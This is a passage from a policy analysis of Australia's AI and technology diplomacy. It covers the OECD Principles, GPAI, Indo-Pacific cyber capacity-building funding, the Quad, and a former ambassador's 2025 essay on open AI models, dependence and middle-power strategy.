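The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They include five principles for the people and organisations that build or run AI, and five recommendations for governments on research, data and computing, policy, jobs and international cooperation. Australia's industry department published its own AI Ethics Framework that November, after public consultation on a paper from Data61, part of the national science agency. The two documents match closely, and neither is binding. Devitt and Copeland set out both.

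| OECD principle | Nearest Australian principles |
| --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity | Human-centred values; fairness |
| Transparency, and the ability to challenge outcomes | Transparency and explainability; contestability |
| Robust, secure and safe systems | Reliability and safety; privacy protection and security |
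| Accountability | Accountability |

Australia has more principles than the OECD mainly because it split up the OECD's. Its most useful change is to contestability, which calls for a "timely process" when AI significantly affects a person, a group or the environment. The OECD principles put more weight on democracy and the rule of law, and they also address governments, while the Australian framework is for organisations that use AI.

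Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which started in 2020 with Australia as a founding member. Its founders first imagined a body like the UN's climate science panel, which assesses evidence and does not make rules. Members supported the OECD's approach and contributed experts, who worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. By April 2024, GPAI had 29 members and about 120 experts, some of them Australian.

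Feakin did not mention the OECD or GPAI to the British MPs, even when one asked him about global standards and norms, or in his introduction to the Strategy. DFAT described GPAI in a box in the Strategy's chapter on ethics, and the action plan lists DFAT first among the agencies responsible for shaping ethical principles abroad. But the industry department wrote the Australian framework and has represented the country at later GPAI and AI summit meetings. Feakin publicly represented a strategy that endorsed this work, but that does not show that he negotiated any of it.

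Since he left office, the OECD has revised both its definition of an AI system, in 2023, and the Principles themselves, in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The revised Principles emphasize false information and the environment more. They also call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, a danger largely missing from Feakin's list of AI risks.

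According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and Australia supported the merger at a meeting in New Delhi. Australia and other members reaffirmed the Principles that December in Belgrade, at the first summit after the merger, according to the department's *Australia supports collaborative AI research through GPAI Belgrade Declaration*. The partnership has since grown to 46 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Much of that growth came from the merger, which brought in OECD countries that had never joined GPAI. The partnership now publishes a guide to help governments turn the Principles into policy, which Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes as non-prescriptive.

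### Newer commitments and the AI Safety Institute

The industry department again sent officials to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Australia signed another non-binding statement supporting AI that is safe, ethical and respectful of human rights (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*). The United States and the United Kingdom, two of Australia's closest partners, did not sign. In December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan, which Charlton, the assistant technology minister, called the government's "central instrument" for giving businesses certainty about regulation.

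The government had announced an Australian AI Safety Institute the month before, to begin work inside the industry department in early 2026. Its job is to monitor and test advanced AI, advise the government and regulators, and share findings with similar institutes abroad, but not to regulate. The announcement came about eighteen months after Australia supported cooperation between such institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The institute could give Australian diplomats test results that other countries want to see, which the diplomats have often lacked in these negotiations.

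### What voluntary rules have changed

The OECD Principles have had their clearest effect on other official texts. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on them within weeks, and the European Union's binding AI Act uses a definition of AI very close to the OECD's. Countries with very different governments can also adopt the same standard. SESEC reports that China's AI standards committee has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. A company that sells surveillance systems could be certified under this standard, which requires companies to assess how their AI affects people but largely lets them decide which effects are acceptable. Such a standard can improve how a company is run without promoting many of the liberal values that Feakin wanted standards to spread.

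There is less evidence about what companies do differently. In case studies summarised by Devitt and Copeland, the industry department worked through Australia's ethics principles with businesses, which found the principles relevant but some hard to apply. The businesses wanted training, certification and worked examples, and they expected the government to follow the principles first. The case studies record these views but do not measure whether anyone received a fairer decision or a safer product.

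Standards have more effect when a law relies on them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European standards written for it, so an Australian company selling high-risk AI in Europe will have a strong reason to follow them. Standards Australia has no vote in the European committees that write these standards.

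## What did he want from partnerships in the Indo-Pacific and the Global South?

Feakin wanted Australia's neighbours to be able to judge new technology for themselves before buying it. As ambassador, he pursued this mainly through training and advice. After leaving government, he argued that emerging economies also needed a better product to choose, and that the United States should supply it.

### What Australia paid for

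Feakin told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Australia focused mostly on the Indo-Pacific. A country could become a priority for economic or national security reasons, or because it needed capacity building, meaning aid and training to help it assess, secure and govern technology for itself. His clearest example was 5G, since many governments were still deciding whose equipment to buy.

He said Australia was spending A$4 million over four years on this work when he started, and "just shy of $100 million" over a similar period by 2021. The first figure is right. In a 2017 announcement, the Australian Foreign Minister's *International Cyber Engagement Strategy*, ministers added A$10 million to the A$4 million from the year before. The second figure is harder to trace, but it is close to the total the government had announced by then. The amounts below come from the 2021 Strategy, the Australian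 Foreign Minister's *Launch of Australia's International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021) and ZDNet's *New Australian cyber package includes AU$37.5m Indo-Pacific investment*.

| Announced funding | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Cooperation Program | A$34 million | 2016–2023 |
| Extra for Southeast Asia | A$20.5 million | 2020–21 to 2023–24 |
| Extra for the Pacific | A$17 million | Announced in 2021 |
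| Cyber security in Papua New Guinea | A$14 million | 2018–19 to 2021–22 |
| Partnership with India | A$12.7 million | Four years from 2020 |
| Total | A$98.2 million | |

Feakin may have reached his number some other way. If he did add up these items, he was comparing four years of spending with about eight.

DFAT's *Capacity Building* gives a later total of A$71.9 million for 156 initiatives in 24 countries between 2016 and 2024. This almost matches the first three rows of the table, which suggests the government did spend the money. That is about A$9 million a year, or A$460,000 per initiative.

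Very little of the programme seems to have concerned AI. DFAT describes all 156 initiatives as cyber cooperation and capacity building. The closest to AI work was A$11.9 million for critical technology standards in Southeast Asia, but DFAT's call for proposals, which fundsforNGOs republished, did not name AI. Even if all of that money had gone to AI, it would have been only a sixth of the programme's total. DFAT also supported a programme that Standards Australia ran with the national standards bodies of seven countries, including Vietnam and Malaysia. Feakin endorsed it, telling Standards Australia that international standards were "critical to fostering security and prosperity across our region".

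The successor programme, for which DFAT has promised A$43.2 million until 2028, also concentrates on cyber security. Its projects include an adviser for Palau after cyber incidents there in 2024 and help for Laos in responding to attacks. This is useful groundwork, because a ministry cannot safely give its records to an AI system if hackers can get into its email, but helping a government choose or govern AI would take much more.

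DFAT also recognised that advice has limits, writing in the Strategy that some states might feel they had to put immediate connectivity ahead of security. Australia could offer these states more than advice, including an A$2 billion infrastructure fund for the Pacific and Timor-Leste and a 4,700-kilometre undersea cable linking Sydney with Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. A government considering a cheap Chinese network therefore had an alternative to compare it with. Australia had no similar offer in AI.

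### India and the Quad

Australia's partnership with India focused more on research. In June 2020 the two governments agreed to cooperate on cyber security, digital trade and critical technology. The agreement came with A$12.7 million for joint projects by Australian and Indian businesses and researchers, and for helping other countries with cyber security.

The first three grants went to teams that included the University of Sydney, La Trobe University, two Indian Institutes of Technology and the Indian telecommunications company Reliance Jio. The teams worked on ethics in quantum computing, critical technologies and next-generation telecommunications, with up to A$500,000 a year each, according to Information Age's *Australia to lead Indo-Pacific cyber strategy*. The fund has continued beyond its original four years. Funding Centre's *Australia-India Cyber and Critical Technology Partnership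 Grant* lists a round in late 2025 worth A$1.6 million.

Australia also worked with India through the Quad, a diplomatic grouping with Japan and the United States. In 2020 the Australian government set up the Quad Tech Network, which funds public research on technology policy at think tanks and universities in the four countries. In September 2021 the Quad's leaders issued principles under which shared democratic values and respect for human rights should shape how technology is designed, developed, governed and used. Feakin makes a very similar argument, but the principles are a statement by the four governments.

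The Quad's later principles on standards are more specific. The four governments want industry to lead standards work, participants to decide by consensus and outsiders to be able to follow the process. They oppose using standards to force companies to hand over technology, and they want standards to address privacy, security and unwanted bias. AI appears once in the principles, in a line about diverse data sets. Both documents are voluntary, and it is hard to identify any AI standard or product that resulted from them.

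The Strategist's *The Quad's role in tech diplomacy* (2023) called the scope of the Quad's technology working group "fairly modest". The group's work consisted mainly of principles, coordination and dialogues. Japan and India had traditionally been more cautious about joint technology work than Australia and the United States. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publishes The Strategist, had just hosted the group's first investment forum, so it had little reason to understate the group's work.

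By 2026 attention had moved away from the Quad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a long analysis of how countries such as Japan could cooperate on AI, does not mention it. The main forum it discusses is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

### The 2025 essay

Feakin wrote about poorer countries in his essay for Aspen Digital. He wrote it after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which it discusses, and no later than 20 May, when his profile there already listed it.

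In an essay addressed to Washington, he argued that the emerging economies of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, which he called the Global South, would help decide who leads in AI. He said China was winning them over with cheap, ready-made systems that left them dependent on it, while the United States was pulling back. He wanted Washington to respond with open models, new sources of finance and a policy of "strategic AI autonomy". The essay does not mention Australia.

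Feakin's evidence that these countries matter is uneven. He pointed out that they have about 85 per cent of the world's population and a majority in many international forums. He also credited Brazil with a pivotal role in UNESCO's guidelines on AI ethics, but those guidelines are not binding. He noted that these countries supply valuable data, such as the African medical records Google used to train a system to detect tuberculosis. In that case, though, an American company made the product, and Feakin himself described many of these countries as "tech takers".

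His better evidence is that they can choose between suppliers, because a supplier that might lose a customer has to offer something. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN did this by acknowledging China's plan for governing AI while promising to collaborate with the United States. Kazakhstan went further in 2026, when it signed up to Pax Silica and joined a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls middle powers in this position "technological swing states" and argues that research on superpower rivalry has often overlooked them.

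### Does a Chinese open model create dependence?

Feakin thought that China mostly sells finished AI systems and the infrastructure to run them, and does less to help countries build their own. He named Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek as suppliers of "turnkey" products, including surveillance and smart-city systems. He had described this in less detail in London, as "authoritarianism in a box". He wrote that China also provides research hubs and training, but that the recipients still come to rely on Chinese clouds, data centres and software.

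The Social Science Research Council reports that Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for data centres and 5G laboratories in Africa. It also cites estimates that Chinese firms are funding ten times as much new power capacity there as American firms. These figures show that Chinese companies are present, but a country depends on them only if it would have difficulty replacing them.

How much a country risks by using Chinese AI depends on what it buys, and Feakin did not distinguish between two quite different products. Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system that answers patients' questions in the local language. If it rents a service from a Chinese cloud company, the patients' records are stored on the supplier's computers. The supplier can raise the price or end the service, and the ministry may have to rebuild much of the system to move elsewhere.

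The ministry could instead download an open model from DeepSeek and run it on its own computers, or pay any hosting company to run it. It could then keep the records in the country, and DeepSeek could not switch the model off.

The ministry still depends on DeepSeek for better versions, and the model may contain political censorship or security flaws that are hard to find. The ministry also needs expensive chips, and if it has to rent them from Huawei, it is in much the same position as the first ministry. But most of the dependence that worries Feakin comes from the cloud rather than the model. He partly recognised this when he wrote that DeepSeek's openness let developers in the Global South adapt its models to their own needs.

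Open models also weaken his older argument about values, which relied on design choices being hard to undo. Users can retrain an open model to remove some of what its makers put in. That should make democracies less worried about Chinese open models, but it also lets another government adapt an American one for surveillance. Feakin hoped that American open models would spread "democratic values and transparency", but openness alone cannot guarantee this.

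He conceded, in one sentence, that openness makes AI easier for adversaries to exploit and harder to deploy responsibly. He did not explain why, but the main difficulty is that nobody can recall a model after its release. People can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. He wanted export controls that "balance openness with security" but did not say which models would be too dangerous to release. This is a serious gap, because a more capable open model is more useful to both poor countries and attackers.

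### What Washington did next

As evidence that the United States was retreating, Feakin cited the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid and its refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement. The administration was also supporting Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure at home. He designed his remedy to suit that administration by avoiding the need for aid money. American science agencies would fund open models, and the government's development finance corporation and export-import bank would help pay for AI infrastructure abroad.

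In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which included versions of both ideas. It encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards. It also directed the Commerce Department to assemble export packages of American chips, models and software for allies, and listed the same two finance agencies among those that should help. There is no sign that the essay influenced the plan, but Feakin had correctly judged what this administration might accept.

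He was less accurate about the retreat itself. The United States did pull back from aid and multilateral agreements, but it was also pushing its technology abroad. In May 2025 Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider…* described Washington and the big American companies as trying to force other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, thought American strategy was still unclear, but warned that once the two powers settled on their strategies, they might leave little room for other countries.

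That room has since narrowed. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, Kazakhstan might have to choose between Pax Silica and any such initiative.

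Access to American AI has also proved easy to lose. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Feakin's fear that a foreign government would use AI as leverage had been about China.

His definition of "strategic AI autonomy" has the same blind spot. He meant that countries should have access to "trusted and diversified" models without depending on Chinese infrastructure, and he proposed American cloud platforms as one way to provide this. But Chatham House reports growing concern, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from companies based in the United States even when the data is stored abroad. A country that moved from a Chinese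 cloud to an American one would change which government could reach its data. It would gain more autonomy by running an open model on its own computers.

The United States has not clearly won over the countries Feakin wrote about either. In 2026 Jane Munga wrote in Carnegie's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Washington was racing to build the most advanced AI but missing a second race to spread it. She wrote that African developers choose a model for practical reasons, including whether they can afford it.

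### Sovereignty or adoption

Other researchers wrote about dependence in 2026, mostly from the perspective of richer countries. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the most advanced AI to their own governments and economies. Feakin made a similar point in 2021, when he wrote that the advantage would go to countries that could harness innovation. Ball has worked on AI policy in the White House, whose export plans depend on other countries adopting American AI.

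Brookings is more concerned about what happens if the supply stops. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries keep some independent capacity in the parts of AI that matter most and accept dependence in the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Their governments would promise to buy from one another's companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, while European governments have offered at most €10 billion for new AI computing centres.

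Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives countries four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with others, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Feakin's "diversified" models are a form of hedging. Chatham House and Brookings agree that no middle power can match American or Chinese spending.

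The suspension of Anthropic's models supports Brookings' view of the danger, since a country that had adopted them widely would have lost them overnight. But Brookings' plan may not be affordable, as Brookings itself estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Japan's Noetra project, the starting point for the plan, is expected to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so Washington would still have leverage over it.

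Brookings also suggests a much cheaper precaution: keeping open models ready in case access to other models fails. A hospital could then still get answers, though they might be worse. This is probably the best argument for Feakin's preference for open models, and it applies whether Beijing or Washington interrupts access.

Australia has more options than most of the countries in Feakin's essay. Brookings names it as a possible later member of its coalition, and DFAT noted in 2021 that Australia could supply many of the critical minerals used in high-tech hardware. Supplying them would be one way to specialise. A government such as Tonga's has much less to bargain with. It can still choose its AI model and its hosting company separately, so that losing one does not mean losing both, but it needs officials who know how to do that. Australia could train them, though its current programme in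 the region mostly teaches governments how to deal with hackers.
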